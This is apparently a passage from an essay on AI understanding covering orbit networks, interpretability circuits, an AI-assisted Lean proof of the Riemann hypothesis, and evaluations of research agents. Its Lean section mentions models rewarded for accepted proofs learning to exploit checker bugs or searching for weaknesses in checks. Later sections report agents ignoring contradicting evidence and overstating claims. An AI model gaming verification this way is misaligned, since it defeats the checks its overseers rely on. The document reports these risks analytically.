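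Force is the most telling of these quantities. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense as physics. One was

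*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),

which does not contain the distance to the sun at all. When they applied the same procedure to a simple reference model that had access to the true state, they recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The test was therefore one that a system could pass.

The comparison may look unfair because the reference model received the masses, while the network had to infer them. A light planet's path around a heavy sun barely depends on the planet's mass, so the path cannot reveal the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test orbit in the training data. Since the masses do not change along an orbit, the network then only had to account for distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, and the formula was still wrong.

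Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this only roughly. It therefore could not compute distances well enough to calculate an inverse-square force. Vafa and colleagues' experiment is good evidence about that network, but weak evidence that transformers in general cannot learn such a law.

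Vafa and colleagues also ran a much smaller test on three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions along a planet's path and the true strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but called the values "outcomes", without saying that they were forces. Most of the results were poor, even though the formulas that fitted the models' answers were simpler than those from the orbit network.

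All three models can state Newton's law when asked, but they failed to apply it to an unlabelled column of numbers. An analyst who thought of trying an inverse-square relation could have computed the distances from the coordinates and fitted the ten known values closely. Real datasets often contain badly labelled columns, so this small test is closer to research practice than the larger one. But it covers only five systems and three models from 2025, and a current agent with a code interpreter could try many candidate formulas in seconds.

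### Features, facts and circuits

Behavioural tests do not show how a network arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining and altering the network's internal activity. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings from this field to argue that language models have forms of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what is connected.

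The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity, called a feature, in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they set this feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This intervention is important because a pattern could accompany a topic without affecting the output.

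State-of-the-world understanding, the middle tier, connects features into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. It can also involve tracking changes. The main evidence for this is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Two research teams read the contents of the board's 64 squares from the network's internal activity. When they altered its record of a disc, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

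Vafa and colleagues got less favorable results in their own experiments with Othello. They trained networks on the game and then taught them to report the whole board. The reported boards often contained errors, but the errors frequently left the legal moves unchanged. On new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because a network can hold information about the board and use it to choose moves, yet not use all of it when the task changes.

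Beckmann and Queloz say a network has principled understanding, their highest tier, if it replaces many memorised facts with a procedure that generates them. Their main example comes from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around at 113 like hours on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13.

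At first the network got the sums in its training data right and other sums wrong, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. This happened only when the training penalised large parameters, which favours a compact procedure over a long list of answers. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the procedure the network had learned.

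1. The network turns each number into an angle. The number *a* becomes 2π*ka*/113, where the frequency *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network stores the cosine and the sine of the angle.
2. It combines the two numbers using rules from trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The result is the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b*. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network never has to subtract 113.
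3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It does all this at several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency separates the candidates badly. Here are the scores for 55 + 71 at two frequencies, chosen for illustration:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 20 | Sum |
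|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

At frequency 1, the wrong answer 14 scores almost as high as the correct answer, 13. At frequency 20, 14 scores much lower, but 30 scores almost as high as 13. Only 13 scores high at both frequencies. The actual network used five frequencies, which kept the correct answer safely ahead of the others.

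A part of a network that carries out a procedure like this is called a circuit. To confirm that the network relied on the circuit, the researchers disabled it and measured how well the network performed with memorisation alone. They then disabled everything else and measured how well the circuit performed alone. They found that the circuit had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and that the penalty on large parameters later removed the memorisation.

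Nobody taught the network trigonometry or the rule for modular addition. Its success is hard to reconcile with the view that training on prediction can produce only stored patterns, and it counts against Zhang's claim that such networks cannot perform exact operations. Zhang replies that tidy circuits result from unnaturally uniform training and would not survive training on mixed text. This network did learn only modular addition, but Beckmann and Queloz also cite circuits in full-sized language models, including one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tracks how close a line of text is to its maximum length.

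### Several mechanisms at once

Large models rarely rely on a single circuit. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at roughly 92, another determines that the last digit is 5, and a third determines that the last two digits are 95. Together they produce the answer, 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which range from memorised text and crude shortcuts to circuits that embody a principle. They compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

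A model can contain a mechanism that reasons correctly but is outweighed by others. Researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, along with others that respond to its content. For example, the argument that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions, is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though they are absurd. Models were less likely to accept it than an equally valid argument that apples are fruits, because the mechanisms that respond to content had outweighed the one that processes logical form.

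Beckmann and Queloz conclude that this mix of shortcuts and principles weakens the grounds for trust. A good record may rest partly on shortcuts, as in their example of the doctor, and even a principle the model has may not determine its answer in the next case. They accept that people also use shortcuts, but think people can notice and override them in favour of a simpler, more general explanation.

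This is a good reason to test a model before trusting it with unfamiliar material, but it isn't evidence that a particular answer is wrong. The mechanisms for adding 36 and 59 are nothing like what most people learn at school, but 95 is the right answer. The apples case does show a defect, because the models' judgements changed with the content when the logic stayed the same. Knowing the mechanism helps predict where else this will happen, including in research, where a sound analysis sometimes leads to a conclusion that seems implausible.

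### When a strange mechanism leads to errors

Liu and colleagues trained improved orbit networks that developed two different mechanisms for the same task. They used continuous coordinates instead of bins and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With only the last two, which are enough to work out a planet's position and velocity, the network developed a roughly Newtonian mechanism, and its internal activity encoded the force almost perfectly. With 100 positions, the mechanism was roughly Keplerian, and the internal activity encoded the force less precisely but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly.

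The Keplerian network made better predictions because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. So the network without the deeper law was more reliable on ordinary orbits, much as LOOK-UP outscored EQUATION in the example of the falling objects.

Liu and colleagues expect the order to reverse on cases very unlike the training data, but they call this speculation and did not test it. Physics gives their expectation some support. If a second heavy body passes near the planet, the planet's path is no longer an ellipse, so a network that continues ellipses will predict it wrongly. A network that computes only the sun's pull would also be wrong, unless it could compute the new body's pull as well. A network that uses forces can therefore still fail in a new situation.

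Tests of transfer, in which a system must apply what it has learned to a different task, measure this more directly. Vafa and colleagues gave their Othello networks new tasks, such as deciding which colour had more discs on the board. Networks whose extrapolations had respected the state of the board tended to do better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the task and the measure. These figures are rough because there were few networks. Even without the correlations, a failure to transfer is relevant to research, since a researcher with a new dataset wants to avoid this kind of error.

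Researchers can run such a test on their own problem without access to a model's internals. They can simulate data with a known answer, in which either one assumption of the usual method fails or the true effect contradicts common belief, and then check what result the model gives. If it gives the textbook result anyway, they have found a weakness that asking it to explain the method would probably have missed.

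## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that people do not yet understand

Machines can check results more completely in mathematics than in any other field. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, rather than as an ordinary paper. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct, although nobody had read it through.

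### The hypothesis and how the proof came about

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number *s* with real part above 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The positions of the zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. Because the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √*x* · log *x*. Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about the Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of related functions.

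The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a similar problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes to high order at every solution. A polynomial of limited degree can do this at only a limited number of points, which bounds the number of solutions. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing to high order. Alpöge brought in an idea from a simplified setting and guided the work towards a place where it might apply, and Claude then took over much of the technical work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code.

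### What a proof checker does

A formal proof includes every step, even those that a journal proof would leave for an expert to fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes Lean's check as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. To prove that every multiple of 4 is even, for instance, one takes a number 4*k*, gives 2*k* as its half, and derives 4*k* = 2 · (2*k*) from the rules of multiplication. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, checks whether each step of the finished proof applies a permitted rule correctly, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The result does not depend on whether a person or a language model found the steps, or on whether they were found by insight or guesswork. If the author has left a gap, Lean lists it among the theorem's assumptions.

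Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) why this claim can still mislead, especially when an AI wrote the code. OpenAI had just released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard wanted people to ask whether the formal statement matches the theorem they have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

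A kernel does not check whether a statement is the intended one. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

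The Riemann hypothesis was safer in this respect, because people had put a formal statement of it in Mathlib before Claude found a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the statement the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Under this statement, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The statement excludes 1 because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, even at 1, where mathematicians leave ζ undefined.

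Other theorems lack this safeguard. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. When Buzzard wrote on Xena, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

To compile a proof, a computer has to work through all the code without an error, which takes a powerful machine when there are millions of lines. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he refused to make any claim about the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof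 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled on the University of Waterloo's servers.

Code that compiles may still prove something other than the intended theorem, for instance if it changes a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Rubinstein also listed the assumptions behind the theorem and found only the three axioms that Lean mathematics normally uses.

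Lean itself could also be wrong. It recently had a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept an invalid proof, and a model rewarded for accepted proofs might learn to exploit such a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have formal proofs, which assume set theory, that they cannot accept an invalid proof. The checkers read an export that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere.

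On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through six checkers, and all accepted it. It rewrites the same argument, so it is not an independent proof, but a mistake would now have to go undetected in two very different bodies of code.

### Which process is the reliable one

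Mathematicians now believe the Riemann hypothesis because of a proof that none of them has followed. Reliabilism, whose classic statement is Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), explains how their belief can be justified. Someone who recognises a friend across the street is justified in believing that the friend is there, even though she cannot explain how her brain recognised the face, because face recognition mostly produces true beliefs.

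Goldman treated reasoning separately, because a good inference from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. He required reasoning to be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are true. A proof checker exceeds this standard, because if the axioms hold and the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, an accepted theorem is true unless the software or hardware has failed. Goldman added that a belief is not justified if another reliable process available to the person would have led them to give it up. A mathematician would therefore not be justified in trusting a Lean proof while ignoring a published report of the bug it exploited.

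Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They were thinking of scientific simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers may believe a result if the computation behind it is reliable, which they can judge from four indicators. The first is verification and validation, which means testing that the program computes what it should and that its results match what it is meant to represent. The second is robustness, or whether the result survives changes to the model. The other two are the method's record of successes and failures and the knowledge of the experts who build and use it.

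The Riemann proof does well on all four. Comparing the formal statement with Mathlib's was a form of validation, and different checkers on different machines gave the same result. Proof assistants such as Lean have a long record, and Hales's list includes the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. Experts had vetted the statement.

Reliabilists still have to say which process they mean, a difficulty that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called the generality problem. Here the process could be "ask a language model for a proof" or "ask a language model for a proof and believe it only if it passes the checks". Let *r* be the share of candidate proofs that are sound and *f* the chance that the checks pass an unsound one. If sound proofs always pass, the share of accepted proofs that are sound is

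*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Suppose one candidate in a thousand is sound and the checks pass one unsound candidate in a million. Then 99.9% of accepted proofs are sound. Without any check, every unsound candidate is accepted (*f* = 1), and only 0.1% of accepted proofs are sound. The reliability therefore comes from the checking, which includes people's work to confirm that the statement being proved is the right one. The model's ability determines how long people have to wait for a proof that passes.

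However, *f* can change, because a model that makes thousands of attempts and learns from the ones that pass is in effect searching for weaknesses in the checks. This is a good reason to use several independent checkers.

The sceptic's argument depends on the premise that reliable analysis of new cases requires comprehension. Lean's kernel comprehends nothing in any of the usual senses, yet it finds gaps in long formal proofs more reliably than an expert does. Unlike Searle's imaginary room, it is a real counterexample, but it is narrow, and people who understood logic wrote its rules. Whether Claude comprehended the mathematics remains open, and the certificate is equally good either way. Claude's part in finding the proof is evidence of functional understanding, and a defender of the premise can argue that no system could have found such a proof without it.

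### Reasons that a person can reflect on

Critics of reliabilism think a reliable process is not enough to justify a belief. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is, or even that clairvoyance is possible. Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. BonJour argued that Norman's belief is still unjustified, because from his own point of view he has no reason to hold it.

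*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* makes a similar objection to reliance on language models. It distinguishes the reliable transmission of truths from reflective knowledge, in which a person understands why a claim deserves belief. Models can come close to transmitting truths reliably when someone else has established them, but they cannot reflect for the user. The paper argues that people who leave reflection to reliable models will have less incentive to understand anything and will become worse at the judgements their professions require.

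This is a strong objection to believing whatever a chatbot reports about number theory, but a much weaker one against Rubinstein. Unlike Norman, he can explain why he trusts the checks, repeat them on other machines and name the results that would have made him doubt the proof. The paper acknowledges that people sometimes cannot examine the basis of a claim, and says they should then assess its source. Buzzard's four questions are one way to do this.

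The checks do not show why the theorem is true, which mathematicians usually learn from a proof. Buzzard told The Register, in a remark that McBurnett quotes, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Whether a proof must give insight

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Lean code falls short of being a proof, which they define as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They also argue that a proof lets a mathematician believe a result without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle she can work through it alone. They accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often rely on one another outside their own fields, but they argue that people can check these proofs because they can understand them.

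Anyone with a large enough computer can check the Lean proof too, but has to rely on a program for nearly every step. How much this matters depends on how well people can check proofs without one. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page attempted proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist and Masullo's former supervisor, had been reading it for months. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, McBurnett reports, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis itself. One failed attempt doesn't show how reliable human proofs are in general, but months of expert reading had not settled whether this one worked.

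Conrad also criticized Alpöge, telling the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof he did not fully understand. The number theory blogger Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, arguing that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, and that it would have made no sense for Alpöge to throw this one away when others can try to understand it. A reader of the blog pointed out that mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups although nobody understands the entire proof.

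The mathematician Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, explains why mathematicians could easily treat truth and understanding as one goal. Work on a hard problem used to produce new techniques, trained students and textbooks, so a solution was a fair sign that understanding had grown. A system that aims only at solutions can produce them without that growth. In Tao's account, mathematicians find a proof, verify it, explain it, digest and accept it as a community, and work it into the standard theory, often in a more general form with a better argument. AI has sped up the first two steps, so unexplained proofs may pile up. Tao regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification, and would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

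That is a standard for what mathematicians should publish and reward. It gives no reason to doubt the theorem, and knowing that the theorem is true is useful by itself. Many results assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalization, and some of them no longer need the assumption. One concerns Gary Miller's test for prime numbers, which tries to show that a number *n* is composite by doing a calculation with each of the bases 2, 3, 4 and so on. Eric Bach showed that, if the generalized hypothesis holds, every odd composite *n* fails for some base no larger than 2(ln *n*)². For a 100-digit number this limit is at most about 106,000, so a number that passes for every base up to that limit is certainly prime, whether or not anyone knows why the hypothesis is true.

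Insight also helps a mathematician see which parts of an argument are essential, where else they might apply and what to ask next. Tao points out that AI tools learned their mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries making clearer. If people stopped clarifying new results, later models might have poorer material to learn from. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the Lean proof lacks something valuable, but whether to call it a proof is a separate question from whether the hypothesis is true.

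### How far people can follow the proof now

People began trying to understand the proof at once. On the day it was released, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked it as the least digested of three new AI-assisted results, because the other two came with papers that people could read. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes and from two estimates that it proves using published theorems. The upper bound depends on thirteen further hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright.

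McBurnett lists three more resources available by the end of November: a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, an interactive map of the argument, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps it accepts without proof. By then, Axiom had also extended the method to similar functions for whole families of number systems, assuming that three published theorems hold. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians attended Jack Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. People can therefore follow the general argument, but Rubinstein's and Adriazola's accounts still rely on the Lean code for some steps.

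AI-written guides also need checking. Tao finds that models often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. Very smooth prose also removes the signs of difficulty that would help a reader see where to slow down, so she may feel that she has understood more than she has. The Lean certificate does not cover a guide in English either. In a paper that Torres summarises, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen looked at OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They showed that its Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof, so a successful check of one may provide no information about the other.

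### A check that few analyses have

Few research analyses can be checked this completely. A complete check requires a claim exact enough for a machine to process and rules that determine whether the claim follows. Suppose an economist asks a model whether a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment in one region. A program can confirm that the code runs and that the regression coefficients were calculated correctly, but no rule determines whether a neighbouring region is a fair comparison.

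Researchers can still use partial checks, such as trying the method on simulated data with a known answer, but these miss some errors. If a check misses half of all faulty analyses (*f* = 0.5) and 60% of a model's analyses are sound, the formula gives a 75% chance that an analysis that passes is sound. If 90% are sound, the chance rises to 95%. It hardly matters whether the model is right once in ten attempts or once in a thousand when the checker is as strict as Lean, but a researcher using a check this weak also has to know how often the model is right.

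## Research agents: accurate statements, missing reasoning

Researchers can evaluate an AI system's analyses by checking the statements in its finished reports or by examining how the system arrived at them. The two approaches have led to very different conclusions about research agents, which plan and carry out long investigations with little supervision. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had experts check one agent's statements and reported that 79.4% were accurate. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined how other agents reasoned. They found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs analysed and concluded that such a process cannot justify the agents' results.

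### Checking an agent's statements

Kosmos is a product of the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and others searching the literature, and stores summaries of the results for the next cycle. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes reports in which every statement links to a piece of code or a publication.

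Mitchener and colleagues, many of whom work for the company, picked three reports they considered representative and extracted 102 statements. They gave these to outside experts but withheld the code and papers behind each one. To check a data analysis result, the experts ran their own analysis and judged whether it supported the statement's central idea, even if the numbers differed somewhat. For a statement about the literature, they looked for support in publications. For an interpretation, they judged only whether it was a reasonable inference from results they had to assume were correct. The experts could answer "unsure", but if that was because the statement was unclear, Mitchener and colleagues clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

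The published percentages correspond to the counts below. The 95% intervals show how much uncertainty samples of this size leave.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

There were only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from little more than a third to more than three quarters. Kosmos was probably more accurate in data analysis than in interpretation, but the gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 50 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because there were only three reports and statements from the same report can share a mistake.

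The experts' comments show how the two kinds of error differ. One report, on the brains of mice that had cooled into a state resembling hibernation, contained a slip in calculation. It described a very strong correlation between two substances, but an expert who repeated the analysis found only a weak one and suspected that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. In another case, the expert did not dispute the numbers but rejected the inference. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that the researchers had kept warm. The report presented this as a sign that the brain rebuilds its membranes to cope with cold. The expert objected that the difference might be too small to matter, and that untreated mice, at 30.6%, did not differ measurably from either group.

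The experts took the results as given, so the figure for interpretation measures what Goldman called conditional reliability. But the results are sometimes wrong. If 85.5% of findings hold up and 57.9% of inferences from them are reasonable, about 49% of interpretations are reasonable inferences from a correct finding. This assumes that each interpretation uses a single finding and that the two kinds of error are unrelated.

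Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. A system that can run a test but has a poor grasp of what the result means would make this mistake. But many scientists make it too, and the experts did not check human-written reports for comparison.

Each account of a discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. At the overall accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and a reader would have to check the claims to find out which. The links to code and papers make checking easier, but Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

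Mitchener and colleagues also highlight seven discoveries. Three reproduce earlier human findings that Kosmos did not consult. In the study of cooled mice, its estimates for 15 substances almost exactly matched those of the original researchers. Because both used the same data, the match confirms the calculation but not the biological finding. A discovery about ageing provides better evidence. Kosmos found that in neurons from a brain region vulnerable to Alzheimer's disease, the genes that normally keep a certain fat on the inside of the cell membrane become less active with age. When this fat is on the outside, it signals immune cells to remove the neuron. Mitchener and colleagues found a similar but smaller decline in mouse data from another research group.

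These seven are selected successes, so they are weak evidence of how often Kosmos makes a discovery. People also contributed more than a dataset and a question. The prompt for a run on solar cells included a warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated a measure of cell performance, and an instruction to use the values in a summary table instead. Somebody had to know enough about solar cells to notice the error.

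### Checking how agents work

Ríos-García and colleagues built test environments in eight areas of chemistry, materials science and physics. In some, the agent had to carry out a known procedure, such as placing a molecule on a model of a catalyst surface or operating a real atomic force microscope. In others, it had to form and test hypotheses on problems such as identifying unknown ions in a simulated laboratory by adding reagents, or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

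They tested three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, in more than 25,000 runs. Each model worked inside two scaffolds, the software that runs a model in a loop and passes its requests to tools. One scaffold, ReAct, makes the model write out its reasoning along with its actions. The other only handles tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest model overall, and these are some of its average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

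| Task | Kind | ReAct | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a molecule on a surface | Procedure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Train a program to predict a material's property | Procedure | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Operate the microscope with all settings given | Procedure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Operate the microscope with only the objective given | Procedure | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Infer a hidden electrical circuit | Hypotheses | 0.73 | 0.73 |
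| Identify ions from 3 to 5 candidates | Hypotheses | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Identify ions from 15 or more candidates | Hypotheses | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Work out a molecule's structure (harder set) | Hypotheses | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Ríos-García and colleagues emphasise the contrast between near-perfect scores on procedures and poor ones on hypothesis-driven work. The table only partly supports this. The agents failed completely at the microscope when they had to choose the settings themselves, and they inferred circuits about as well as they handled some of the procedures. Performance seems to depend on how much guidance the agent received as well as on whether the task calls for hypotheses.

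Agents also had trouble repeating their success on the ion and structure tasks. The chance that every attempt would succeed fell below 5% after four to six attempts. The choice of tasks helps explain this drop, since the experiment used ones that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A system that succeeds half the time succeeds five times in a row in only 3% of cases.

In the same experiment, the researchers gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results when the task was to train a prediction program, but in the ion and structure tasks, agents improved only if they received nearly the whole run. If they received nearly the whole of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less. They rarely recovered from a bad line of inquiry, although in the ion task the replayed steps would also have used up some of the limited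 sample.

### How the researchers turned traces into graphs

A trace is the written record of an agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasoning. To study how agents treat evidence, Ríos-García and colleagues turned about 620 traces into graphs. They used only traces from ReAct because it records reasoning explicitly.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. It supported each label with a quotation from the trace.
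2. In a second pass, it drew arrows between the steps. An arrow could mean that a test addressed a hypothesis, that evidence informed a judgement, or that one hypothesis replaced another.
3. The researchers then searched the graphs for fixed patterns. A hypothesis without an arrow to a test counted as an untested claim, and evidence that informed no later hypothesis, judgement or commitment counted as ignored.

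The agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and made untested claims in 53%. In 26%, they changed a belief because evidence refuted it, and in only 7% did they run several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

Some of the failures are obvious. In one trace, the agent proposed that a compound was an isopropyl ester. The simulated spectrum for that ester had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote that the compound could not be an isopropyl ester, but then attributed the mismatch to simulation errors and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

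### What counts as ignored evidence

The 68% figure is much weaker evidence than this example. A trace counts toward it even if the agent left only one result unused; Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* specifies "at least once". If an agent gathered 20 results and had a 5.5% chance of leaving each one unused, about 68% of its traces would count.

The labelling rules also mean that some evidence will almost inevitably appear unused. Every tool output counts as evidence, even a message that a file has been saved. An arrow can lead from evidence to a hypothesis, a judgement or a commitment, but not directly to the next action. If an agent looks up a crystal structure and passes it straight to another tool, the graph cannot show that the agent used the result. The labelling model also had instructions to leave out uncertain arrows, and each omission can make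 evidence look ignored.

These rules probably explain why the agents seem to have ignored evidence most often where they did best, since an agent that gathers little evidence has little to ignore. The rate was 82% for procedures and 60% for hypothesis-driven tasks. It was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, which failed at nearly everything in ReAct and produced many malformed responses.

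Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and agreed with the labelling model 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. But they were checking labels the model had already assigned, which makes a wrong arrow easier to catch than a missing one, and evidence counts as ignored when an arrow is missing. One of the study's own examples is doubtful for this reason. An agent received a list of 20 candidate molecules, one of which was correct, and supposedly never used it. Yet the agent wrote that it was looking back at the list and would focus on the candidates with a particular chemical group, so it did use the list, though badly.

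The 26% figure is also easy to misread because it is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing refuted it. It would be fairer to compare traces in which refuting evidence changed a belief with traces in which a contradiction remained unresolved, although one trace can contain both.

| Model | Belief changed after refutation | Contradiction left unresolved |
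|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 8% |

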